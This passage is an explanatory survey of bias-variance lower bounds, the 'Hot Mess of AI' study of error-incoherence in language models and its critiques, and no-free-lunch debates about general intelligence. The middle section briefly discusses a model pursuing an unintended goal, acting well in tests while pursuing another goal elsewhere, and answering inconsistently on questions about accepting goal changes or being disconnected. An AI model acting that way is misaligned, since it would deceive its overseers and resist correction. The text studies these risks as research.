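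The simplest bound of this kind is a form of the Cramér-Rao inequality that allows for bias. Let θ be the true value of the quantity to estimate. Let B(θ) be the bias when θ is the truth, B′(θ) the slope of that bias as θ changes, and V(θ) the variance. Then

V(θ) ≥ (1 + B′(θ))² / F(θ)

F(θ) is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the distribution of the data changes with θ. For four years of house-price records with normal noise of variance 4, F is 4/4 = 1. If an agent multiplies the mean of the records by c, the bias is (c − 1)θ, which has slope c − 1, so the variance must be at least c². The shrunken mean has exactly this variance, so no other estimate from the four records, however clever, can have the same bias with less variance.

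The variance can be zero only where the slope of the bias is −1, which means that the average estimate doesn't change with θ. If the slope were −1/2 or lower throughout a range of θ of length L, the bias would change by at least L/2, so its size would reach at least L/4 somewhere in that range. A method whose bias is always smaller than L/4 in size must therefore have a variance of at least 1/(4F) for some value of θ in the range.

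Cramér-Rao needs the distribution of the data to vary smoothly with θ. Derumigny and Schmidt-Hieber replace it with inequalities that compare two possible distributions, P and Q. If X is any estimate computed from the data, one of these inequalities is

(E_P[X] − E_Q[X])² ≤ χ²(Q,P) · Var_P(X)

Here E_P[X] is the average of the estimate X if the data come from P, and Var_P(X) is the variance of X under P. The chi-squared divergence χ²(Q,P) is the average, under P, of (q/p − 1)², where q/p is the ratio of the two probability densities. It is small if P and Q are hard to tell apart using the data.

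The proof uses the fact that E_Q[X] − E_P[X] equals the average, under P, of (X − E_P[X]) times (q/p − 1). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the square of that average is at most the average under P of (X − E_P[X])², which is Var_P(X), times the average under P of (q/p − 1)², which is χ²(Q,P).

For example, suppose the true value is 0 or 1, and we measure it once with normal noise of variance 1. The divergence is then e − 1, or about 1.72. An unbiased estimate averages 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, so its variance must be at least 1/(e − 1), or about 0.58, in both cases.

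Allowing some bias lowers this floor. If the bias is at most b in each case, the two averages differ by at least 1 − 2b, and the variance must be at least (1 − 2b)²/(e − 1). The floor is 0.37 when b is 0.1 and 0.15 when b is 0.25. When b is 0.5 the floor is zero, and a method that always answers "one half" achieves it.

An unbiased method can reach a variance of 0.58 in only one of the two cases. If x is the measurement, the estimate (e^(x − 1/2) − 1)/(e − 1) is unbiased in both cases, with a variance of 0.58 when the truth is 0 and 4.3 when the truth is 1. Reporting x itself gives a variance of 1 in both cases. If the method must be unbiased for every true value between 0 and 1, a related inequality implies that its variance is at least 1 for some of those values.

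The inequality holds however the method computes X, so it applies to a network with a trillion parameters as well as to a simple formula.

Derumigny and Schmidt-Hieber's main results concern targets such as an unknown curve, which no fixed number of parameters can describe. Suppose a learner estimates the height of the curve at one point from n noisy observations spread along it. All it knows about the curve is that it has a certain degree of smoothness, β, and is not too large. A natural method is smoothing, which here means averaging the observations near the point, and a wider window brings less variance but more bias. The theorem shows that every other method faces a similar choice:

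(worst-case bias)^(1/β) × (worst-case variance) ≥ constant/n

"Worst-case" means the largest value over all the curves that the learner must allow for. The constant depends on β and on how large the curves can be. For curves with a limited slope, β is 1, so halving the worst-case bias doubles the lower limit on the worst-case variance. More data relaxes the limit, but slowly. With a thousand times as many observations, the best achievable worst-case squared error falls by a factor of about a hundred, whereas the squared error of a plain average would fall by a factor of a thousand.

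A follow-up paper, *Lower bounds for the trade-off between bias and mean absolute deviation* (Derumigny and Schmidt-Hieber, 2023), measures scatter by its average size instead of its average square, so rare, extreme estimates count for less. Methods with small bias still face a lower limit on scatter, but the result is considerably weaker.

### Problems with a weaker trade-off or none

These results don't establish the trade-off for every problem. Derumigny and Schmidt-Hieber note that models with a fixed, finite number of parameters typically don't have this trade-off. For example, the sample mean is unbiased and has finite variance, as does ordinary least squares below the threshold in the table above. The Cramér-Rao inequality still sets a minimum variance for an unbiased method, and the shrinkage example shows that some bias may reduce the total error. But the variance need not grow without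 limit as the bias approaches zero. The difference is how much data there is per parameter. When examples far outnumber parameters, there is enough data to estimate each parameter separately, but no dataset is large enough to estimate a curve's height separately at every point.

Some of the bounds hold only in the worst case. A method that always returns the same curve has neither bias nor variance if that curve is the true one. The James-Stein estimator also has small bias and small variance when the true values are near the point it shrinks towards. A theorem about all methods therefore can't rule out low bias and low variance on one particular target. For estimating a curve at one point, however, Derumigny and Schmidt-Hieber prove that if a method's worst-case bias shrinks with n as fast as the best overall error does, its variance has a lower limit at every curve that is not too close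 to the edge of the permitted class.

Even where a trade-off exists, the best method may not balance bias and variance. Suppose there are n unknown numbers, at most s of them nonzero, and one noisy measurement of each. If s is much smaller than the square root of n, any method with the best possible rate of error has a worst-case squared bias of order s·log(n), while its variance can be as small as order s. With a million numbers, log(n) is about 14, so nearly all of the worst-case error may come from bias. This happens because a good method sets small measurements to zero, which removes a lot of noise but also loses some real signals.

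If a method reduces the worst-case square of that bias to a small enough fraction of s·log(n), its variance has to grow by a factor that is a power of n. But when the task is to estimate the sum of the squares of the n numbers, with a limit on how large that sum can be, an unbiased method can achieve the best possible rate of error if s is at least of the order of the square root of n. The trade-off can therefore disappear when the quantity being estimated or the number of non-zero values changes.

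The results also don't cover adaptive settings, in which the learner has to estimate from the data how smooth the curve is or how many numbers are nonzero. Neural networks usually have to do this. The gap doesn't suggest that large models escape the trade-off, because adaptation adds bias, according to Derumigny and Schmidt-Hieber.

### What size changes and what it leaves fixed

The lower bounds are compatible with double descent. The double-descent experiments enlarge the model while keeping the sample fixed, and they show that the number of parameters is a poor guide to variance. The lower bounds apply to every possible method, of any size, given the same sample and class of targets. A large model can do better than a small one and still satisfy these bounds, because the small one was usually far from the limit.

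A larger model has a larger hypothesis class, but it doesn't add information to the sample. Derumigny and Schmidt-Hieber prove a version of the data processing inequality, a standard result that no transformation of the data can increase the divergence between the distributions it might have come from. The two normal distributions in the example above are therefore as hard to tell apart for a large network as for a small one.

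The limit itself changes only when the problem changes, for example when the learner has more data, less noisy data, or reliable knowledge that rules out some of the targets. If a learner knows that a curve is a straight line, it can estimate the height at any point without bias and with variance proportional to 1/n for n data points. A built-in preference for straight lines brings much the same benefit if the curve is close to straight.

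Large models are usually trained on more data, so their success alone doesn't show how much the extra parameters contributed. A fair test compares the large model with a smaller one that has a well-chosen penalty and is trained on the same data. In the example with missing features, the smaller model did better.

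## Bias and variance in the mistakes of current AI models

In the classical decomposition, variance measures how much a method's answers differ across training samples. A single trained language model can also give different answers to the same question, because it draws each next piece of text at random from a list of probabilities. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) applies the decomposition to this variation by keeping the model fixed and averaging over its repeated answers to each question.

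The paper examines how very capable AI systems are likely to fail. Many researchers worry about misalignment, in which a system competently pursues a goal that its designers didn't intend. Such a system would go wrong in the same direction each time, which is bias. A system might instead fail erratically, which is variance. In 2023 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, conjectured that more intelligent agents behave less coherently, and he called this the hot mess theory.

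### Error-incoherence

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's total error that comes from variance. For a set of questions,

error-incoherence = sum of the variances / sum of the errors

Hägele and colleagues assume no irreducible noise, so the error on each question is the squared bias plus the variance. The score ranges from 0, when the model makes the same mistakes every time, to 1, when all of its mistakes are inconsistent.

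Suppose two models each try to write the same program ten times. An automated test scores each attempt 1 for a pass, which is the target, and 0 for a fail.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Total error | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Squared bias | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| Variance | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Model B fails one-eighth as often as Model A and has a lower variance, but its error-incoherence is far higher. This is because error-incoherence on a single test always equals the pass rate. If the pass rate is p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). They add up to 1 − p, and error-incoherence is the variance's share of that total, which is p.

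With many tests, the ratio is the probability that a randomly chosen failure would become a pass if the model tried again. A model that always passes nine tests and always fails the tenth has the same average error as Model B, but its error-incoherence is 0 because trying again never turns its failure into a pass.

### The models and tasks

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open models from the Qwen3 family with up to 32 billion parameters. All can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The tasks were difficult science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions on AI safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its goals.

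They collected at least 30 answers to each question. For GPQA and MMLU, they wrote ten versions of each prompt, each starting with different example questions, and collected three answers to each version. They scored the software repairs by squared error, as in the table, and the multiple-choice answers mainly by logarithmic loss.

They also trained small transformers (the type of network behind language models) to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. The networks had 47,000 to 5 million parameters and wrote each step as a string of digits. Bias was the gap between the average end point and the true minimum. The networks always chose the most probable digit, so the variance came from 4,096 different starting points, not random sampling.

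### Longer reasoning and larger models

The clearest finding by Hägele and colleagues is that error-incoherence was higher on questions the models reasoned about for longer. This held for every task and every frontier model they measured. In the software tasks, error-incoherence rose with the number of actions the model took. On GPQA, the Qwen3 models had almost the same error-incoherence at a given reasoning length whatever their size, although the larger ones were more accurate.

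The effect of size was less consistent. Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. As the models grew, error-incoherence fell on the easiest questions but tended to rise on the hardest, though they describe the latter trend as noisy. Larger models had less bias and less variance even on the hardest questions, but the variance fell more slowly than the bias and so became a larger share of the error. The Gemma 3 models followed a similar pattern on MMLU, but the Llama 3 models showed no rise in error-incoherence on the hardest questions.

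In the networks that imitated an optimiser, bias fell much faster than variance as the networks grew. Hägele and colleagues conclude that these networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

They also include a survey from Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 essay. Five people ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The more intelligent entities tended to rank as less coherent. This is evidence about how people use the two words, but only weak evidence about how AI systems behave.

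### Averaging repeated answers

If variance causes most of a model's errors, averaging its answers should remove most of those errors. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question, each answer giving a probability for every option. They averaged the answers in groups of E, with E up to 32. The variance fell in proportion to 1/E and the bias stayed the same.

For example, a model with a squared bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.3 has a total error of 0.4 and an error-incoherence of 0.75. Averaging ten answers reduces the variance to 0.03, the total error to 0.13 and the error-incoherence to 0.23. The total error stays above 0.1 however many answers the user averages.

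This remedy often doesn't work for systems that act in the world, since they can't undo an action and try again. It also helps less when a model repeats the same wrong answer. In the preprint *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) examined this problem for majority voting, which picks the most common of several answers. Althoubi compared the same Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off.

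Althoubi drew eight answers to each of 1,171 problems from five collections, using two sizes of Qwen3. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when the models reasoned first. For the larger model on GPQA, the probability of a match rose from 0.61 to 0.74. Taking a vote among the answers can't remove a mistake that most of them share. But reasoning also reduced the number of wrong answers, which left fewer problems that voting could get wrong. In a wider comparison of eight models on mathematics problems, voting removed about a quarter of the remaining errors whether or not the models reasoned first.

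### Whether long reasoning causes the scatter

Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty alone could explain why error-incoherence rises with length. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this, so they also compared answers to the same question, splitting each question's answers at the median reasoning length. The two halves were about equally accurate, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half. They found the same pattern when they split the software attempts by number of actions.

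This comparison holds the question fixed, but it doesn't show that extra reasoning causes the scatter. A long argument may be able to reach more of the options than a short one, whichever model writes it. Or a model may reason for longer on attempts where it has already made a mistake.

Experiments that deliberately change how long a model reasons are better evidence of cause, and their results are mixed. Hägele and colleagues raised the reasoning budget, a setting that lets a model reason for longer, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. But in a 2025 experiment by Ghosal and colleagues, cited by Althoubi, forcing a model to continue past its natural stopping point made its answers more varied and less accurate. It may matter whether the model uses the extra reasoning to correct its mistakes.

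### The ratio and the danger

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the ratio doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. In its example, a model has a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all of the model's error is variance, but it could still pursue goals contrary to human interests. By the same measure, a broken model that gives the same answer to everything would count as very coherent.

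A co-author of the paper replied that a high ratio would still be good news, because any unintended goal would then tend to change from one run to the next. This is a fair point about situations the tests cover, but a model could behave well in tests and pursue another goal elsewhere, in which case the tests would detect no bias.

Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts. The first is the model's average departure from the goal it was trained on, and the second is the gap between that goal and what its designers wanted. Greater capability may shrink the first part and the variance, but it doesn't correct a badly chosen training goal. They worry that the second part would then make up most of the error, so they recommend more work on how designers specify goals.

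Another dispute is about why incoherence should persist. Hägele and colleagues argue that a language model is a dynamical system, which moves from one state to the next as it writes, and that almost no dynamical systems optimise for a fixed goal. According to the critique, almost none produce grammatical English either, yet language models do, because training doesn't pick systems at random. The author accepted the comparison but said that every such property takes a lot of effort to train. He added that AI companies work on reducing the total error, not on changing how it divides between bias and variance. The argument about dynamical systems therefore can't settle how the error divides, which has to be measured.

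### Changes to the paper and blog post

The critique also argues that the paper exaggerates the effect of size. The paper's abstract stresses that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings", but in most experiments error-incoherence stayed the same or fell with size. For Gemma 3, it fell in four of the five groups of questions. One of the paper's authors replied that two of the three main lines of evidence, the survey and the imitation optimisers, show a clear rise with size, but those two are the furthest from working language models.

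One of the blog post's authors said that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The same author agreed that some passages in the post overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. The term changed from "incoherence" in the conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* to "error-incoherence" in the revised paper. In the amended blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent".

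The revised abstract still suggests a future in which AI systems sometimes cause industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. Results on exam questions and software repairs are weak evidence for such a broad forecast.

### How correct answers raise the score

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues make a more technical objection in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026). In the experiments on model size, each multiple-choice answer is a single letter. The scoring program assigns that letter a probability of 1 and the others 0, then replaces each 0 with about 10⁻¹² because logarithmic loss can't handle zeros. It then takes the geometric mean of these probabilities over all the answers.

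Suppose a model answers A eight times and B once, and A is correct. The geometric mean for A is 10^(−12/9), or about 0.05. For B it is 10^(−96/9), or about 0.00000000002. After the program rescales these to add up to one, A has nearly all the probability. The average answer is therefore correct, so the bias is almost zero and the program counts the single mistake almost entirely as variance.

In general, let g be the share of answers that are correct and m the share that match the most common answer. Then

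error-incoherence ≈ (1 − m)/(1 − g)

If the most common answer is the correct one, m equals g and the ratio is about 1, no matter how rarely the model errs. Graham and colleagues ran the original program on four invented sets of nine answers. The last column of the table below shows the result for the same answers under squared error.

| Correct answer A | Wrong answer B | Wrong answer C | Error-incoherence, logarithmic loss | Error-incoherence, squared error |
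|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.997 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.940 | 0.50 |

Under either loss, the model that is right eight times out of nine scores as more incoherent than the one that answers at random. Squared error gives less extreme values, so the choice of loss explains only part of the problem.

The same thing happens over a whole set of questions. Suppose a small model answers ten questions ten times each. It always gives the same wrong answer to five of them and gets each of the other five right seven times. It departs from its most common answer 15 times and makes 65 mistakes, so its error-incoherence is 15/65, or about 0.23. A larger model always gives the same wrong answer to one question and gets each of the other nine right nine times. It departs from its most common answer 9 times and makes 19 mistakes, so its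 error-incoherence is 9/19, or about 0.47. The larger model is more accurate and more repeatable, but its error-incoherence is about twice as high.

Graham and colleagues then reanalysed the original data with four other measures, including how often two answers to the same question disagree and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. The same was true on GPQA.

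This reanalysis undermines the idea that larger models behave more erratically, since they answered the same questions more consistently than smaller ones. It doesn't show that Hägele and colleagues miscalculated. They define error-incoherence as a share of total error and point out that this share can rise while the total falls.

The finding on reasoning length holds up better. Models are less accurate on the questions they reason about for longest, so the effect that Graham and colleagues describe should, if anything, lower the score on those questions, but the score rose. The main results for Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini also used a probability for each option instead of a single letter, which avoids the most extreme values.

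### Contradictions on clear questions

A model's answers can vary for reasons other than confusion. Hägele and colleagues give an example in which Sonnet 4 switched between two options on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected. They chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the data. A model might switch like this because the question has more than one reasonable reading, or because the model has no preference and must still choose. Graham and colleagues therefore wrote 175 short questions meant to rule out both explanations, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers.

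They put each question 20 times to 16 chat models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Claude Opus 4.8, which was itself one of the 16, sorted the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each position, the effective number of positions is e^H, where

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

A model scores 2 if its answers split evenly between two positions, and 1.22 if one of its 20 answers differs from the rest. The 16 models averaged 1.06. The share of questions on which all 20 answers agreed ranged from 71% to 94%, depending on the model.

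The test can detect contradictions when they are common. Graham and colleagues also ran it on versions of GPT-4.1 that had received extra training on narrow sets of examples. A version trained to write insecure code averaged about 2.4 positions, and it gave five incompatible identities in 20 answers when asked who it was.

Graham and colleagues don't claim to prove that the 16 models are coherent. The clear-cut questions tend to be those that companies already train their models to answer in a set way. The models also ran with reasoning switched off or set to low effort, so the test provides little evidence about long reasoning.

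### Consistent preferences

A model's preferences can be consistent even when there is no right answer, and larger models again seem to be more consistent. Graham and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Mazeika and colleagues, *Utility Engineering*, which gave AI models thousands of choices between two outcomes. The researchers then fitted a statistical model that gives each outcome a score, which varies somewhat at random from one choice to the next, and predicts that the AI will choose the outcome with the higher score at the time. A good fit means that the choices roughly follow a single ranking, and the fit improved steadily as the AI models grew.

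Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar challenged this conclusion in 2026. If a model picks A over B, it should also pick a version of A with more of whatever made A attractive over B. According to Graham and colleagues, models at every level of capability often failed this test. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) reports that reasoning reduced the inconsistency. A ranking can therefore fit a model's choices among the original outcomes well and still fail to predict the model's choices when those outcomes change.

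Forcing a model to choose can also create an apparent preference. In a separate 2025 study, Khan and colleagues added a neutral option to such comparisons, and GPT-4o chose it every time.

### Evidence from newer models

Hägele and colleagues did their research in the summer of 2025, and no one seems to have repeated their measurement on the much stronger models that have appeared since. Other studies measure how much answers vary but don't divide the error into bias and variance.

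Evidence suggests that larger models are more consistent on single questions. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested six sizes of Qwen3 on reworded versions of the same questions. The larger models changed their answers less often, as did models with reasoning switched on, but even these models remained fairly unstable.

The results are less encouraging for agents, which carry out tasks through many actions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that agents often completed a task on one run and failed it on another. Smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can attempt a task in more ways.

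Two agents with similar success rates can also differ in consistency. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave coding agents five attempts at each of a set of programming tasks written by experts. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks on 26.6% of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra on 23.4%, but scores on a single task typically varied more for Opus 5.5 (a standard deviation of 13.6 points) than for Astra (7.3 points). Astra earned full marks on all five attempts at 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for Astra, so it would be the better choice for someone who can run a task several times and check the results.

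## No-free-lunch theorems and the need for assumptions

In the experiment by Mingard and colleagues, a learner that picked at random among all the rules fitting its data did no better than chance. The no-free-lunch theorems, the best-known version of which David Wolpert published in the 1990s, show that no learner does better on average than this random one if every possible target counts equally.

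### Eight rules for three kinds of papaya

Suppose an island has three kinds of papaya, and all papayas of one kind taste the same. A rule labels each kind tasty (T) or not tasty (N), so there are 2³ = 8 possible rules.

| Kind | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 | Rule 5 | Rule 6 | Rule 7 | Rule 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | N | N | N | N | T | T | T | T |
| 2 | N | N | T | T | N | N | T | T |
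| 3 | N | T | N | T | N | T | N | T |

A visitor tries kinds 1 and 2 and likes both. Only rules 7 and 8 fit these results, and they disagree about kind 3, so any prediction about it is right under only one of them. Each of the other three possible pairs of results also leaves two rules that disagree about kind 3, so every learner is right about kind 3 under exactly four of the eight rules.

The proof works for any number of kinds. For any kind that the visitor hasn't tried, each rule can be paired with the one that differs from it only on that kind. Both rules produce the same sample, so the learner makes the same prediction under both and is right under exactly one. Every learner therefore scores one half on unseen cases, averaged evenly over all rules. This is true however the learner arrives at its prediction, so a larger model or more computation wouldn't help.

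*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives an example in which all possible learners have the same distribution of mistakes, not just the same average. A learner predicts on each of three mornings whether breakfast will be tasty, knowing only how the earlier mornings went. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible learners. Each learner makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three histories, and three mistakes in one history.

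Wolpert concluded that standard methods have no formal justification unless one assumes something about the target. For example, cross-validation holds back part of the sample and keeps the method that best predicts that part. Anti-cross-validation keeps the method that predicts it worst, yet does just as well on Wolpert's average. He stressed that he was not claiming the two work equally well in practice.

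The result also depends on right-or-wrong scoring. If the labels are 0 and 1 and the score is squared error, the best learner ignores its data and always answers one half. Its error is 0.25, compared with an average of 0.5 for a learner that always answers 0 or 1.

### A task that each learner fails

A second kind of no-free-lunch theorem doesn't depend on averaging evenly over all tasks. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove one for yes-or-no problems in which the number of training examples is less than half the number of possible cases. For every learner, there is a task on which its true error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, even though some rule makes no errors on that task.

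The proof starts with 2m equally likely cases. A sample of m examples leaves at least half of them unseen. Averaged over every way of labelling the 2m cases, the learner gets half of the unseen ones wrong, so its average error is at least 1/4. Its error must be at least as high as this average on at least one labelling, and that labelling is the task the learner fails. The even average is only a step towards this conclusion about a single task.

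The constants 1/8 and 1/7 follow from the lower bound of 1/4 on the expected error. Let p be the probability that the error on this task is 1/8 or more. The error is never above 1, so its expected value is at most p + (1 − p)/8. Since the expected error is at least 1/4, p must be at least 1/7. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2025) contains a version of the whole proof that a computer can check.

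Another learner does solve the task, but the simplest such learner ignores the data and always returns the task's correct rule. A more useful learner has a small hypothesis class that happens to contain that rule.

More data helps only if it covers much of the domain. If there are at least k times as many possible cases as examples, the expected error on the worst task is at least 1/2 − 1/(2k). Twenty yes-or-no features make about a million possible cases, so with 10,000 examples that error is at least 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A learner relying on data alone would need at least 524,288 examples, half of all possible cases, to escape the theorem, and every further feature would double that number.

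The alternative is to restrict the hypothesis class. The class may still be infinite, like the set of rules that call a papaya tasty if its softness is below some cut-off. If one of these rules is correct, 74 examples are enough for an error of at most 5% with 95% confidence. The number of examples needed depends on the class's VC dimension, the largest number of cases that its rules can label in every possible way. It is 1 for cut-offs and 4 for rectangles in the plane of colour and softness.

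If a class of rules has a finite VC dimension, there is a sample size at which the learner will probably find a rule nearly as good as the best in the class, whatever the task. If the VC dimension is infinite, no sample size guarantees this for every task. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David sum up the problem with such classes: "If someone can explain every phenomenon, his explanations are worthless." The class of all rules on an infinite domain has an infinite VC dimension, but so does one class of wave-shaped rules with a single adjustable number.

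### Chollet's argument against general intelligence

François Chollet, who created the Keras software for neural networks, drew a much broader conclusion in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He argued against the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI slightly better than people at solving problems would design a better AI, which would design a better one still.

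1. No problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems.
2. There is therefore no general intelligence, and an intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem.
3. Observation agrees: a Go program is specialised in Go, an octopus in being an octopus, and a human in being human.
4. What an intelligence can do also depends on its body, its surroundings and its upbringing.
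5. So nobody can make an agent arbitrarily intelligent by improving its brain alone.

Only the first premise is a theorem. The second follows from it only if a "general" intelligence must beat chance on average across all possible problems, weighted equally, in which case none exists. If it only has to do well on the wide range of problems that people and machines actually meet, the theorem doesn't rule it out.

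Eliezer Yudkowsky made this objection in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI. He compared several forecasters predicting flips of a coin that may be biased. One always gives heads a probability of 73%. Another uses Laplace's rule of succession, which gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails.

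The table below scores such forecasters by total logarithmic loss over 1,000 flips, in bits. Lower is better.

| Result of 1,000 flips | Always 50% | Always 73% | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 730 heads | 1,000 | 841 | 846 |
| 70 heads | 1,000 | 1,789 | 372 |
| 500 heads | 1,000 | 1,172 | 1,005 |

On the coin that suits the 73% forecaster, Laplace's rule does almost as well, and on the other two it does far better. If the flips have no pattern to find, it costs only five bits more than always saying 50%. A person is more general still, because a person would notice that heads and tails were alternating, which Laplace's rule can't do. (Solomonoff's universal prior covers every pattern that a program can produce, but no program can compute it.)

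Laplace's rule is more general than the 73% forecaster only in a world where coins tend to have a fixed bias. If every sequence of flips is equally likely, the next flip after a thousand heads in a row is still as likely to be tails as heads. The even average in Wolpert's theorem describes such a world. In a 1995 analysis quoted by Sterkenburg and Grünwald, Rao and colleagues call it "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible".

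The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the optimisation version of the theorem trivial, and said that citing it to claim anything useful about the limits of AI was "not a promising sign". In that version, no search method beats brute force on random problems.

Boaz Barak, another computer scientist, disagreed with Chollet without discussing the theorem. He accepted that intelligence alone seldom explains why some individuals have changed history. But he thought scientific progress has been accelerating, because each advance supplies better tools for the next, whereas Chollet thought it was roughly linear.

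### What remains of Chollet's case

Chollet is right that every learner needs an inductive bias. Sterkenburg and Grünwald make the point without giving every possible situation equal weight. They say that any learner that works from data alone will fail in some situations where another such learner succeeds. Yudkowsky also accepts that learners need an inductive bias. He says people can work on the Moon because the past is a guide to the future there too, but they would be helpless in a universe where it wasn't.

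A learner with broad assumptions also needs some experience before it does well on a specific problem. Yudkowsky answers that proving it needs some experience does not prove it needs a lot. In the table, Laplace's rule does five bits worse than a predictor given in advance the coin's 73-to-27 bias towards heads.

The premises about specialisation and surroundings don't depend on the theorem. The premise about specialisation is much weaker now than it was in 2017, when Chollet could point out that each AI system did one narrow task. The language models that Hägele and colleagues tested answer science questions and repair software. How much an intelligence depends on its surroundings is still an empirical question.

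A stronger argument would have to show that breadth reduces performance on real problems. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 forum post, calls the no-free-lunch theorems uninteresting because nobody needs a system that does well in every environment. It then considers what would follow if generalists were far worse than specialists in the environments that matter.

The post multiplies hypothetical scores for a system's social, spatial and scientific intelligence to get its power. If a generalist with scores of (10, 10, 10) and a specialist with scores of (100, 5, 5) take equal effort to build, the specialist is more powerful, at 2,500 to 1,000. The generalist could be more powerful for the same effort if high scores in one area were harder to reach, but the no-free-lunch theorems don't determine how much effort each system takes.

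### LeCun and Hassabis

A similar dispute began in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. His main example, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, was that people are bad at chess compared with machines. Fast Company (2025) reports that he also said people seem general to themselves only because they can't imagine the problems they can't solve, and that there are many "mathematical arguments" for this.

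Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that, because of the no-free-lunch theorems, any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it is learning. But he argued that a general system could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He said brains and today's large AI models are approximately such systems.

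This reply depends mostly on the condition "enough data". The visitor who memorises every papaya can also represent any rule, but has to taste every kind to know it. Even a system that could compute any rule would be subject to the theorem whenever it had to generalise from a small part of the domain.

LeCun's side of the argument has a similar gap. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), he and three co-authors correctly reply that even if brains could compute anything in principle, finite time and memory limit them to a tiny fraction of possible problems. Fifty yes-or-no features give about a quadrillion possible cases, and most rules for assigning an answer to each case have no description much shorter than a full list of the answers. But most of the rules that a brain can't handle are patternless lists of this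 kind, which no one has much use for.

Goldfeder and colleagues also use the theorem to argue that a truly general AI is not feasible, because a system with finite energy and infinitely many tasks could devote almost no energy to each. This would follow if practice at one task never helped with another. They acknowledge that tasks with a common structure can help each other, though tasks can also interfere, and they expect a system that both folds proteins and folds laundry to do worse than a specialist at either task. They cite AlphaFold, a system built specifically to predict the shapes of proteins. That example is evidence about how breadth hurts performance, but it is separate from the theorem.

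Their alternative goal is a system that can learn to surpass people at anything people do, and also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns. No learner could learn quickly across all possible tasks, so this goal also depends on leaving out the useless ones. LeCun and Hassabis therefore agree about the theorem but disagree about whether to call such a system general, and LeCun puts more weight on specialists.

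They also agreed for a time that the technology had far to go. Fortune (2026) reports that at Davos in January both men said large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence, and that Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" it. In a later article in The Decoder, LeCun suggests that these models aren't intelligent at all, because intelligence means solving new problems without prior training. By then Hassabis was saying that humanity was in the foothills of the singularity, the point at which AI would transform the world.

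### Simple patterns in real data

Yudkowsky's objection assumes that the world has regularities a learner can find. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, looked for evidence of such regularities in the data people actually use. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Of all strings of a given length, at most 1 in 512 can be printed by a program that is at least ten bits shorter than the string itself. An even average over all targets is therefore almost entirely over targets with no pattern.

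Real labels can often be compressed. If a trained network predicts a dataset's labels well, one can store the network and a list of corrections instead of the labels. Goldblum and colleagues did this for two collections of photographs and a range of data tables. In most cases, the network, the corrections and the decoding program together took up far less space than the labels. Labels drawn uniformly at random could almost never be compressed this much.

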